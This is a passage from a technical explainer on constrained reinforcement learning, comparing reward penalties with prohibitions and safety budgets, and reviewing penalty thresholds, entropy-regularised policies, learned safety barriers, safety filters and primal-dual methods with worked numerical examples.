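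A limit on the probability of failure during a run needs much less memory. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* adds a single bit to the state, which records whether the run has been safe so far. With that bit and a penalty for failure, dynamic programming works again. But the resulting policies can be what the paper calls "controversial". When every safe action performs poorly on the objective, the optimal policy may choose an action that is likely to cause failure. Once a run has failed, the bit cannot change back, so a second failure does not count against the constraint.

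## Can a penalty in the reward do the work of a constraint?

Many designers subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at each harmful state-action pair instead of writing a constraint. They can then solve an ordinary decision process, for which far more algorithms exist. A large enough penalty enforces a prohibition exactly in any finite process where some policy avoids the harm. If the constraint allows some harm, up to a positive budget, there is often no penalty that makes the right policy the only optimal one.

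In the running example, a penalty of p at (F,stop) leaves the return of "always safe" at 10 and lowers that of "risky at once" to 15 − 0.81p. The safe policy is therefore better when

p > 5/0.81 ≈ 6.17

Above this threshold, increasing the penalty does not change the optimal policy. Penalties of 7 and 7,000 both lead to "always safe".

### A finite penalty for a prohibition

Massiani and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists much more generally. They assume that transitions are deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent in an unviable state fails within T_f steps whatever it does. After a failure, the process moves to a sink state and the agent receives no further reward. A deterministic process with finitely many states always has such a T_f, because an agent that could return to the same unviable state before failing could repeat that loop forever, which would make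 the state viable.

The proof compares leaving the viable states with staying in them:

1. An agent in an unviable state collects at most R_U per step before it fails, where R_U is the largest reward available in those states, or zero if all of them are negative. It then pays the penalty within T_f steps, so its value is at most R_U (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1−γ) − pγ^(T_f).
2. An agent in a viable state can always follow a safe policy, which never pays the penalty. Its value is at least V_min, the lowest optimal value of any viable state under the prohibition.
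3. Let R_out be the largest reward for any pair that leads outside the viable states, and R_stay the smallest reward for any pair that leads to a viable state. Leaving is always worse than staying if R_out plus γ times the first bound is less than R_stay plus γ V_min.

Solving the last condition for p gives the threshold

p* = [ R_U (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1−γ) + (R_out − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

For any penalty above p*, every optimal policy is safe when started from any viable state. Safe policies have the same return with and without the penalty, so the optimal policies of the penalised problem are also optimal under the prohibition. Raising the penalty further only lowers the values of the unviable states.

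In the running example, Z is the sink, A is the only viable state that matters, and T and F are unviable. The process takes one step from T to F, so T_f = 1. The other quantities are R_U = 0, R_out = 15, R_stay = 0.5 and V_min = 10, which gives

p* = (14.5/0.9 − 10)/0.9 ≈ 6.79

This is sufficient but slightly higher than necessary, because the dull action, which no optimal policy uses, sets R_stay at 0.5. Without that action, R_stay would be 1 and the formula would give exactly 5/0.81.

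### How delay raises the threshold

The factor 1/γ^(T_f) makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure, so the threshold rises if the risky action leads through more zero-reward states like T before the process reaches F.

| Step at which the harm occurs | Exact threshold | Threshold from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.17 | 6.79 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 41.1 | 45.2 |
| 50 | 970 | 1,067 |

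The harm is equally certain in every row, so the penalty has to grow only because the agent discounts it. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalise the earliest unviable state they can identify. Moving the penalty from F to T lowers the exact threshold to 5/0.9, or about 5.56, and applying it at (A,risky) lowers the threshold to 5.

To do this, the designer has to know which states are unviable, and a penalty can help find them. If the reward is zero except for a penalty of any positive size on failure, the optimal value is zero in every viable state and negative in every unviable one. With a penalty of 1, the values of A, T and F are 0, −0.9 and −1. For deterministic processes, this calculation gives the same result as backward elimination.

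A discount factor closer to 1 makes a distant penalty count for more, but it can also make safe behaviour less attractive. In the example of the robot on a shelf, Massiani and colleagues set the reward at −1 per unit of time while the robot drives along the shelf and +1 while it falls. The robot can stop at the far end, where the reward is zero. They discount by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ gives later rewards more weight. If the fall lasts one unit of time and the drive lasts five, their formula requires a penalty of about 27 for τ = 0.25, 4.4 for τ = 1 and 5.7 for τ = 20. The required penalty rises again at large τ because the negative rewards over the whole drive to safety count for more.

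The size of the penalty needed can depend as much on the task reward as on the dynamics. In Massiani and colleagues' satellite example, with γ = 0.6, any positive penalty is enough if the only reward is for resting in the desired orbit. They then tried a reward of 1 for being near the right distance from the planet at any speed. A satellite moving too fast to recover could now earn reward on its way to failure, so they needed a penalty of 111. With a reward that was instead negative for high speed and thruster use, some viable states had such low value that the penalty had to be at least 136.

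All these thresholds concern exact optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can hinder exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. They also leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network approximates the values, because changing the network's estimate for an unviable state may also change its estimates for viable ones.

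### A bound from the range of rewards

A designer rarely knows V_min. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a bound that needs only the smallest and largest rewards, the discount factor and a time limit H. They assume that transitions are deterministic and that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps. From then on, the agent receives a penalty of C at every step.

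At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on. At worst, staying safe earns r_min for ever. The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

In the running example, the harm comes two steps after the risky action, so H = 2, and the rewards range from 0 to 15. The bound is about 3.52 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of 3.52/(1−γ) = 35.2 at F. This is more than five times the exact threshold because the bound covers the case of an agent that earns 15 at every step until the violation and nothing if it stays safe.

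The paper's formal assumption measures the time to violation from the first state where the violation is unavoidable, one step after the unsafe action. A designer who chooses H by measuring this way should add one step before using the formula.

When H is short compared with the agent's planning horizon, the bound is modest. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is about 0.106 per step, or a single penalty of 10.6. Thomas and colleagues used these values of γ and H for four simulated robots that had to run without falling or, in one case, without the head touching the ground. Their algorithm updates C from the rewards it observes and uses a learned model to predict violations. It earned similar or higher returns than several model-free safe-learning algorithms, with far fewer violations. When they set C by hand instead, a larger C led to fewer violations but slower learning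 of the task, even though in theory a larger penalty does not make the optimal policy worse.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) go further in *ROSARL*, claiming to have found the exact boundary between penalties that produce safe policies and penalties that do not. They study undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches an absorbing state, such as a goal or a pool of lava. Transitions may be random. A policy counts as safe if, from every starting state, it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. This definition still applies when no policy can avoid the harm entirely.

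Their boundary depends on two properties of the process. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps to an absorbing state, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that are sure to reach one. For the *controllability* C, they take two different policies and find the state where the probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The *Minmax penalty* is then the reward

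min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) D/C }

where R_MIN and R_MAX are the smallest and largest rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues state that optimal policies are always safe if the reward at unsafe states is below this number and always unsafe if it is above.

The idea behind the first half is sound. If the range of rewards includes zero, a less safe policy can earn at most (R_MAX − R_MIN)D more in other rewards than the safest policy. If the less safe policy also raises the probability of an unsafe ending by at least C, a penalty above (R_MAX − R_MIN)D/C outweighs the gain.

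However, the definition of C does not give that difference. If two policies reach the goal by different but equally safe routes, their probabilities of ending safely are the same everywhere, so C is zero and the formula divides by zero. This happens in many ordinary mazes, although the paper says that deterministic tasks have C = 1. Counting only differences above zero would fix the definition. Deterministic tasks would then have C = 1, and the argument for the first half would work for any single penalty of the required size.

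The second half is false even when C is positive. If a single state has a safe exit worth 0 and an unsafe exit whose original reward is −10, then D = C = 1 and the Minmax penalty is −10. Changing the unsafe reward to −5 puts it above the supposed boundary, but the optimal policy still takes the safe exit. In general, the Minmax penalty is only sufficient, though it is sometimes exact. For example, in a chain where every step has a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step away and the goal is two steps away, both the formula and a direct comparison give −2.

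### What the ROSARL experiments tested

D and C depend on every policy in the process, so an agent cannot easily estimate them from experience. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead let the agent record the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far and use the difference as the penalty. This amounts to setting C to 1. The recorded range can only widen, so the penalty never shrinks during training.

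Their first test was a small grid with a goal, a lava cell and a wall. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced its chosen one with probability 0.25. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. With fixed rewards at the lava between −5 and 0, the weakest penalties produced unsafe policies and the strongest slowed convergence. The learned penalty balanced safety and convergence speed well. When they varied the probability of a random action from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties at higher probabilities. Failures still became more common, because the agent started next to the lava.

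The main test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, in a task modified so that any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. The test compared four methods: plain TRPO, a standard learning algorithm; TRPO with the learned penalty; TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier adjusted during training; and CPO, an algorithm built for constrained processes. The last two, the constrained methods, had a cost limit of zero. Each method had 10 runs, with episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

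The three baselines earned high returns but kept colliding with hazards. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. It also lowered the return, partly because the reward encouraged the robot to move straight towards the goal. In a simpler task with one large hazard, randomly replacing actions had little effect on failures or returns over five runs per setting.

These results support the learned penalty as a training method, but they don't test the theorem, because the agent never computes C or D. The experiment compares how well different algorithms find optimal policies, and doesn't show that penalties are a better way to formulate a prohibition than constraints, since both formulations have the same optimal policies when a safe policy exists and the penalty is large enough. Massiani and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on Safety Gym in which penalty methods also did better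 than CPO.

### Random transitions and unavoidable harm

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues covers only deterministic transitions. They expect it to extend to disturbances if the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance does. For a finite process with a fixed start, the polytope of occupancy measures gives a direct proof for prohibitions. Let V_safe be the best return of any policy with zero cost. A deterministic policy with return V and positive cost K is worse than the best safe policy as soon as

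p > (V − V_safe)/K

There are finitely many deterministic policies, so a penalty above the largest of these ratios ensures that no unsafe one is optimal. The occupancy measure of any other optimal policy is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of optimal deterministic policies, so that policy is also safe.

The largest ratio can be enormous when harm is possible but rare. Take the earlier version of the running example in which the brake in T returns the process to A but fails once in a thousand uses. A policy that alternates between risky and brake has a penalised return of

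(15 − 0.00081p)/0.19081

This falls below 10, the return of "always safe", only when p exceeds about 16,160. If the brake fails once in a million uses, the threshold rises to about 16 million. Backward elimination does not depend on these probabilities, but a designer who replaces the prohibition with a penalty needs at least a lower bound on them.

With a penalty of 1,000, the optimal policy takes the small risk from the brake and earns about 74.4 after penalties. Some designers would prefer that to giving up nearly all of the return, but the penalty lets the policy trade risk for reward instead of prohibiting the risk.

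When every policy causes some harm, a penalty can be set too high. In the variant where wear on a machine gives each use of the safe action a cost of 0.02 and each use of the dull action a cost of 0.01, the penalty per unit of cost has three ranges.

| Penalty per unit of cost | Optimal policy | Return before penalties | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.2 | Risky at once | 15 | 0.81 |
| 8.2 to 50 | Always safe | 10 | 0.2 |
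| Above 50 | Always dull | 5 | 0.1 |

A designer who chose a penalty of 100 as a precaution would lose half the return and reduce wear only slightly. Massiani and colleagues expect this kind of loss in systems where no policy can guarantee safety, and recommend a limit on risk for those systems.

A discounted penalty has the same flaw as a discounted budget. It can make guaranteed harm at a late step count for less than a small chance of early harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the discount.

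Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random transitions, but it does not work as stated. They call an action safe if its lowest achievable probability of violation is below some number p, and they assume that any other action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula divides by qγ^H − p and requires this to be positive, but they note that q cannot exceed p, so the divisor is never positive. The problem goes beyond the algebra, because one action may have a violation probability just below the cutoff and another just above it. A penalty multiplies the difference between the two risks, so a tiny difference may need a very large penalty. A cutoff on risk is already a kind of positive budget, and a fixed penalty does not specify where the cutoff lies.

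### The right price leaves the agent indifferent

Massiani and colleagues show the problem with budgets in an example with γ = 0.1. The agent can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or enter a failure state and then a sink. If it chooses failure with probability θ and otherwise stays safe forever, its expected return and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ. With risk limited to 0.01, the best permitted policy chooses failure with probability θ = 0.1 and has an expected return of 0.01.

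Now remove the limit and charge a penalty p on the way to the sink, one step after the reward. The penalised return is

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

For any penalty below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, which has ten times the permitted risk. Above 10, it is θ = 0, which is safe but gets no reward. At exactly 10, the penalised return is zero for every θ, so the right answer is optimal, but so is every other choice, including always failing and never failing.

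The tie between "always safe" and "risky at once" in the running example is of the same kind. The Lagrange multiplier there is 5/0.81 for every budget strictly between 0 and 0.81, so an agent given only the penalty cannot determine which of these budgets to respect.

Szepesvári gives a general argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Once the multipliers are fixed, the penalised problem is an ordinary decision process, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the budget, solving the penalised problem can return a policy that does not solve the constrained problem. He uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multipliers are enough.

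He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move with probability one third, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Only the uniform strategy gives him nothing to exploit. In a constrained process, the agent is in Alice's position and the penalty corresponds to Bob's move. If the agent settles on "always safe", part of the budget is unused and the best penalty against it falls to zero. If it settles on "risky at once", it exceeds the budget and the best penalty rises without limit. Changing the penalty makes no difference only when the policy uses exactly the permitted 0.081.

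This is consistent with strong duality, the earlier result that, with the right penalty weight, the best penalised return plus that weight times the budget equals the best return within the budget. Strong duality guarantees that the constrained solution also solves the penalised problem, but other solutions of the penalised problem may exceed the budget.

The shape of the polytope explains why prohibitions don't have this difficulty. A prohibition restricts the agent to a face, and a linear reward can be higher on that face than anywhere else. A binding budget, however, often puts the only optimum in the middle of an edge. Any linear function whose maximum over the polytope is reached there is constant along the whole edge, so both ends are equally good. No other choice of rewards for the same state-action pairs can avoid this tie.

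A penalty on the total expected cost can put the optimum exactly at the budget of 0.081. Suppose the designer subtracts k times the amount by which the *expected* cost exceeds the budget, with k greater than 6.17. Return rises with expected cost at a rate of 6.17 up to the budget, and the penalised return falls beyond it. But this penalty depends on the policy's entire occupancy measure. The agent cannot receive it as a reward for a single action, because no single action shows how often the policy would cause harm in other runs.

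### What budgets mean for the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Szepesvári distinguishes the advice that research will progress fastest by concentrating on single-objective problems from the literal claim that a single reward function is enough for any problem we want an agent to solve. Budgets challenge the literal claim, and he concludes that the hypothesis is limiting when a problem has constraints on expected totals. He still sees value in the advice, since methods for single rewards can solve constrained problems if another procedure keeps adjusting the multipliers.

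Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite the same hypothesis to support their method and conclude that a scalar reward is enough to solve tasks safely. Their conclusion is compatible with Szepesvári's because they want the agent to minimise the probability of harm, which a large penalty can express, whereas Szepesvári's examples allow a fixed amount of harm.

A defender of the hypothesis could say that a budget is not really a goal. If a designer can say how much return would justify one more unit of harm, that number is the penalty per unit, and the agent should cause whatever amount of harm maximizes return minus the total penalty. If two policies then score equally, the designer would have no preference between them, so the tie would not matter.

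Expected-utility theory partly supports this reply. Its independence axiom implies that a lottery between two options cannot be better than both. A designer with a budget of 0.081 violates the axiom by preferring a mixture of "always safe" and "risky at once" to either policy alone. This is a good reason for a designer who uses a budget as a rough substitute for a penalty to use the penalty instead. But many budgets do not express anyone's preferences between lotteries. A regulator may set a maximum accident rate, or a charging station may have room for a fixed number of vehicles. The agent's operator must meet such limits however much return the agent could gain by exceeding them.

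The defender can also add information to the state, since the hypothesis does not restrict what the state contains. Szepesvári's negative result applies to rewards on the original states and actions. Suppose the state also records the agent's current share of the budget, and an action consists of a probability for each original action and a share for each possible next state. The process can prohibit any action whose expected cost and expected future share add up to more than the current share. A single reward is then sufficient, because each mixture of the original actions is now a single action. This preserves the hypothesis but makes the process much larger, and the list of permitted actions now enforces the limit on harm.

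Prohibitions raise a different difficulty because they violate the axiom of continuity. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers a profitable outcome to a safe one and a safe outcome to a harmful one must also prefer a gamble between profit and harm to safety if the chance of harm is small enough. A prohibition rules out all such gambles. Within one finite process, the probabilities cannot become arbitrarily small, so a finite penalty still works. But no single finite penalty enforces the prohibition in every process the agent might face. A penalty of 7 enforces it in the running example but fails badly in the version with the unreliable brake.

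### Policies that keep every action possible

Many learning algorithms also add a bonus for randomness to the objective, which helps the agent explore but changes the effect of penalties. The usual measure of randomness is the *entropy* of the action probabilities in a state, −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s), which is zero for a deterministic choice and ln n for an even choice among n actions. The agent maximises its return plus α times its discounted entropy, where the *temperature* α sets the size of the bonus.

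The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q(s,a)/α), where q(s,a) is the best total of return and entropy bonus that can follow the action. A finite penalty lowers q for a dangerous action but leaves the exponential positive, so the policy always gives the action a positive probability.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) extend a weaker form of the penalty theorem to this objective, again for deterministic transitions. They call a policy δ-safe if, in every viable state, each action that leads to an unviable state has a probability of at most δ. They prove that, for any positive δ and any temperature, a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy δ-safe and brings it as close as desired to the best policy that obeys the prohibition and receives the same entropy bonus.

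In the running example with α = 1, a penalty of about 8.8 at (F,stop) reduces the probability of the risky action to one in a thousand at each step in A. Reducing it to one in a million takes a penalty of about 17.4. Each further factor of ten adds about 2.8 to the penalty, so a moderate penalty can make the probability tiny, but no finite penalty can make it zero.

An agent that takes the risky action with probability 0.001 per step still has a 0.63 probability of taking it at least once within 1,000 steps. The entropy bonus also lowers the agent's return, because it rewards variety. Even if the designer removes the risky action, the agent takes the dull action with probability 0.38, and its return falls from 10 to about 8.1.

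A designer can recover exact safety after training by using the *mode* of the policy, which always takes the most likely action in each state. In the 2025 paper, Massiani and colleagues prove that the mode is safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. Thomas and colleagues built their algorithm on a method with an entropy bonus, which encourages a randomised policy. Their bound on C makes every unsafe action worse than every safe one, but the randomised policy can still occasionally choose an unsafe action, so the distinction between the policy and its mode matters here.

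The entropy bonus can also make the mode more cautious. Fewer actions are safe near a cliff, so a policy that avoids the cliff can collect less entropy there. The 2025 paper illustrates this on a small grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent has to walk past a cliff to reach a goal. At higher temperatures, the most likely path runs further from the edge. But if the penalty stays fixed while the temperature rises, the entropy bonus eventually outweighs it and the policy becomes less safe, so the designer has to raise both together.

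Massiani and colleagues then trained agents on two simulated robots without disturbances and tested the modes of their policies under random disturbances to the actions, with 100 episodes for each temperature. One task rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees and gave a penalty of 90 for passing 90 degrees. At 40 degrees, the pendulum's motor was too weak to stop it from falling. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. In the other task, a one-legged hopping robot received a penalty of 500 for unhealthy positions, such as a fall. Higher temperatures again made the robot more robust but slowed it down, and some agents learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying healthy.

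## How can an agent learn which pairs to avoid without visiting them often?

Backward elimination and the penalty thresholds both require some knowledge of the transitions. Without that knowledge, an agent cannot distinguish the running example, where (F,stop) is prohibited, from a twin process where stopping in F is harmless, unless it takes the risky action. It must therefore either avoid the action and miss the better policy in the twin, worth 15 instead of 10, or try the action and cause the accident in the original. Only prior information, such as a simulator or a known safe policy, can remove this dilemma. Without it, a learning method can at best limit the number of harmful trials.

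The number of visits an agent needs depends on the kind of constraint. One accident is enough to prove that a pair violates a prohibition, but not that a policy exceeds a positive budget.

### Separating safety from return

Castellano and colleagues give the agent a damage signal D, which is 1 when the agent makes a prohibited transition and 0 otherwise. They then define a value that combines reward and damage:

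E[ Σ (γ^t R_{t+1} + log(1 − D_{t+1})) ]

A step without damage adds log 1 = 0, and a step with damage adds log 0 = −∞. Bounded rewards with a discount factor below 1 have a finite sum, so they cannot make up for any chance of damage.

For every policy, the combined value of taking action a in state s is Q(s,a) + B(s,a). Q is the ordinary return, and B, the *barrier*, is either 0 or −∞. The barrier has no discount factor, so a distant accident counts as much as an immediate one.

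The optimal barrier B*(s,a) is the largest barrier any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. An agent can learn it before it knows its task and reuse it for other tasks.

The split holds for each policy separately, so we cannot get the constrained values by adding B* to the unconstrained values Q*. In the running example, Q*(A,safe) is 14.5 because it includes the return from taking the risky action at the next step. Under the prohibition, the correct value is 10. An agent that estimates returns must therefore exclude unsafe actions from its later choices as well as the current one.

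### Learning the barrier from accidents

The optimal barrier satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

B*(s,a) = E[ log(1 − D) + max_{a'} B*(s',a') ]

To learn it, the agent starts with B = 0 for every pair. Each time it takes action a in s, moves to s' and observes damage d, it applies the rule

B(s,a) ← B(s,a) + log(1 − d) + max_{a'} B(s',a')

A pair's value drops from 0 to −∞ when the agent observes damage there, or when the pair leads to a state where the agent has already ruled out every action. The value never goes back to 0, and the drop is never a mistake, because any observed transition has a positive probability. Learning an expected return takes many more samples, because the agent has to average out random variation.

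In the running example, the first risky action leads to damage at (F,stop), and the agent rules out that pair. On the second attempt, it rules out (T,onward), which leads to a state with no safe action, and on the third it rules out (A,risky). If nobody can interrupt the process after the risky action, all three attempts end in accidents. An agent that stores its transitions can rule out all three pairs after the first accident by reapplying the rule to those transitions in reverse order.

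### How many unsafe trials the agent needs

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* measures *exposure*, the number of times the agent uses a pair with B* = −∞, whether or not damage follows. The paper analyses a learner that repeatedly draws a pair at random from those it has not ruled out, observes one transition and applies the rule. With n state-action pairs, the expected number of draws until the learner has found every unsafe pair is at most

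(L + 1) · (n/ρ) · ln(n + 1)

Here ρ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and L is the lag, the longest the agent may have to wait before the damage from an unsafe pair can appear. Exposure cannot exceed the number of draws, so the bound on draws also applies to exposure.

In the running example, n = 6, ρ = 1 and L = 2, so the bound is about 35 draws. The exact expected number is 15. The learner needs six draws on average to find (F,stop), then five to find (T,onward) among the remaining pairs, and four to find (A,risky). On average, six of the 15 draws use an unsafe pair, but only one causes damage.

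Rare failures take much longer to find. If T also has a brake that fails once in a thousand uses, the learner has to draw the brake about a thousand times to see it fail once. This raises the expected number of draws to about 5,000 and the bound to about 44,000.

The bound does not depend on the discount factor γ or on how close to optimal the final policy must be. By contrast, the number of samples needed to learn a policy within ε of the optimum grows like n/((1−γ)³ε²), according to a result the paper cites. This supports the claim that safety is easier to learn than optimal behaviour, as long as ρ is not extremely small.

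The learner in the theorem can sample any pair at will, which is possible in a simulator but not for a robot that has to travel from one state to the next. An agent that doesn't know ρ also can't tell when it has finished learning. After using a pair 3,000 times without damage, it can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the pair's probability of damage is below about one in a thousand.

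The same paper shows how much harder the problem becomes when some damage is acceptable. Its example is a process with one state and many actions, each with its own probability of immediate damage. If no damage is acceptable, the agent discards an action the first time it causes damage. An action that causes damage one time in ten lasts ten uses on average, and the agent never discards a safe action.

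If the designer accepts a damage rate of up to 0.1, the agent has to compare how likely its observations are under a rate of 0.1 and under a lower rate, such as 0.05. If it discards an action once the observations are 20 times as likely under the higher rate, an action just above the limit lasts about 145 to 180 uses on average. The agent may discard up to 5 percent of the actions with rates of at most 0.05. The test gives no guarantee for rates between 0.05 and 0.1. In simulations with 1,000 actions, looser test settings reduced exposure but led the agent to discard more of the safe actions.

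### Masking unsafe actions

An *action mask* removes the actions that the agent has ruled out, so the agent chooses only from the rest. Castellano and colleagues combined a mask with Q-learning on a small maze where hitting a wall counted as damage. The shortest route to the goal ran through a narrow corridor where two of the four actions led into a wall. They compared 1,000 trials of this method with 1,000 of ordinary Q-learning, in which hitting a wall gave a reward of minus infinity.

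The agent learned the route at a similar speed with and without the mask. Violations levelled off with the mask but continued without it, because the unmasked agent took a random action one time in ten to explore. Even an infinite penalty doesn't prevent these violations, since the agent ignores an action's value when it chooses at random.

The later paper tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moved at constant speed around a 5 × 5 square with an obstacle in the middle. Dividing positions and headings into cells gave 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot first learned the barrier over two million episodes, each ending at a collision or after 100 steps. It then learned to reach a goal using only actions it had not ruled out.

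In tests at several stages of this second phase, the robot with the barrier reached the goal in all 100 runs. An ordinary Q-learning agent reached it in 49 of 100 runs, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. This shows that a barrier helps once the agent has it, but not that learning is faster overall, because the ordinary agent had no equivalent of the two million earlier episodes. The robot with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle than necessary, perhaps because one collision from anywhere in a cell rules out the action for the whole cell.

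### What a safety filter preserves

A mask requires a list of actions, which a robot with continuous steering does not have. A *safety filter* instead checks the action that the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, study what such a filter does to learning. They call a filter perfect if it satisfies two conditions in every viable state:

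- Whatever the agent proposes, the action that the filter passes on leads only to viable states.
- If the proposed action already leads only to viable states, the filter leaves it unchanged.

From the learner's point of view, the filter is part of the environment. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, it receives the reward and next state produced by the replacement action. Oh and colleagues prove three results about this filtered process. First, the agent stays safe throughout learning. Second, any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted processes with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process. Third, a policy within ε of the optimum in the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy in the original process, as long as the same filter stays in use.

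The third result follows from the two conditions. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every unsafe policy into a safe one, so the best achievable return is the same in both problems.

Suppose a filter in the running example replaces risky with safe. Proposing either action then has the same effect, so the agent may learn to propose risky at every step. It earns 10 with the filter, but would take the risky action immediately if the filter were removed. The second condition matters too, because a filter that replaced both risky and safe with dull would reduce the best return to 5.

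The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a viable state, that the transitions and filter stay fixed over time, and that the filter is perfect. It therefore addresses a different question from the barrier bound. A perfect filter already encodes what the agent would otherwise have to learn from accidents, while a partly learned barrier allows every safe action and any unsafe ones the agent has not yet discovered.

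Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. Both filters used a fallback policy that had learned in a simulator to avoid failure. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely.

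With five random seeds per method, the rollout-based filter had no violations while the car learned the goal and circle tasks. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or a standard algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. Violations were counted over 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. Both filters had returns at least as high as the two baselines, and the rollout-based filter had the highest return on the circle task.

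The count of zero failures covers learning the task and excludes any failures while the fallback policy was learning in simulation. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator at every step. It may reject a safe action if the fallback policy cannot stop the car afterwards, so the theorem does not guarantee that the filter preserves the best return. The high returns are evidence that it rejected little of value in these two tasks.

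### Learning under a positive budget

If some policy stays strictly below a positive safety budget, the budget does not rule out any reachable state-action pair entirely. The agent then has to learn how often it can use the pairs that count against the budget, rather than which pairs are forbidden.

*Primal-dual* algorithms do this by adjusting the policy and the Lagrange multiplier in turn, as the method of Qin and colleagues does for limits on density. In each round, the agent finds a policy that maximises its return minus λ times its cost. It then estimates the policy's expected cost C and updates the multiplier:

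λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where d is the budget and η is a step size.

In the running example, the budget is 0.081. If the agent can calculate returns and costs exactly, it chooses a deterministic policy for any fixed λ. When λ is below 6.17, it chooses "risky at once", which exceeds the budget by 0.729. When λ is above 6.17, it chooses "always safe", which leaves the full 0.081 unused. With η = 1 and a starting value of λ = 0, the agent chooses the risky policy for nine rounds and the safe one for five, then repeats a cycle of one risky round and nine safe ones. The multiplier stays close to the right value, but the agent keeps switching between the two policies.

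| Rounds | Risky rounds | Average cost | Total excess, savings deducted | Total excess, risky rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 0.146 | 6.48 | 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 108 | 0.087 | 6.48 | 78.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,008 | 0.082 | 6.48 | 735 |

The average cost approaches the budget, yet the agent keeps running a policy with ten times the permitted cost. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that many guarantees for such algorithms allow this "cancellation of errors", in which a very safe round makes up for an unsafe one. They argue that designers should count only the amounts by which rounds exceed the budget, as in the last column.

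A prohibition stops the oscillation because no policy can go below a budget of zero, so the multiplier λ never falls. In the running example, λ rises above 6.17 after eight risky rounds, and the agent stays safe from then on. But when the harm is rare, as with the brake that fails once in a thousand uses, λ has to reach about 16,160, which takes about 3.8 million rounds at the same step size. Under the barrier rule, the agent needs only enough trials to see the brake fail.

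### Averaging and tightening the budget

The individual policies swing between extremes, but their average converges to the right answer. The agent has to average the occupancy measures, not the action probabilities. If one round in ten is risky, the averaged policy again plays risky with probability 1/91 at each step, not 1/10. The agent can instead pick one of its past policies at random and follow it for a whole run.

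The average cost in the table is always slightly above the budget because of the early risky rounds. The agent can correct this by aiming for a stricter budget. If it uses 0.071 instead of 0.081 in the update, its average cost is within the true budget after at most 692 rounds. Its return is eventually 6.17 × 0.01, or about 0.06, below the optimum.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, prove that an agent can learn from sampled transitions a policy that satisfies its budgets in expectation and comes within ε of the best return. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with about 1/ε⁵ for an earlier method with no violation. Their method tightens each budget by an amount proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of samples, and averages the occupancy measures from all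 rounds to obtain the policy.

The method was tested on a queue that held at most five customers, with one budget on the speed of service and another on the flow of arrivals. Over 200 runs of 100,000 steps, the tightened version satisfied both constraints on average, and its return was similar to the untightened version's.

The "zero violation" guarantee covers only the policy that the agent outputs at the end, not the policies it tries along the way. It also holds only on average over the randomness of training, so a particular trained policy may exceed a budget. The method assumes that the agent can sample any state-action pair and that some policy satisfies every budget with room to spare. It therefore cannot handle a prohibition, which sets a budget of zero on a nonnegative cost, because no policy can bring that cost below zero.

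Müller and colleagues instead try to stop the oscillation during learning. In their method, the agent subtracts a quadratic term from its return:

(1/2η) · max(0, λ + η(C − d))²

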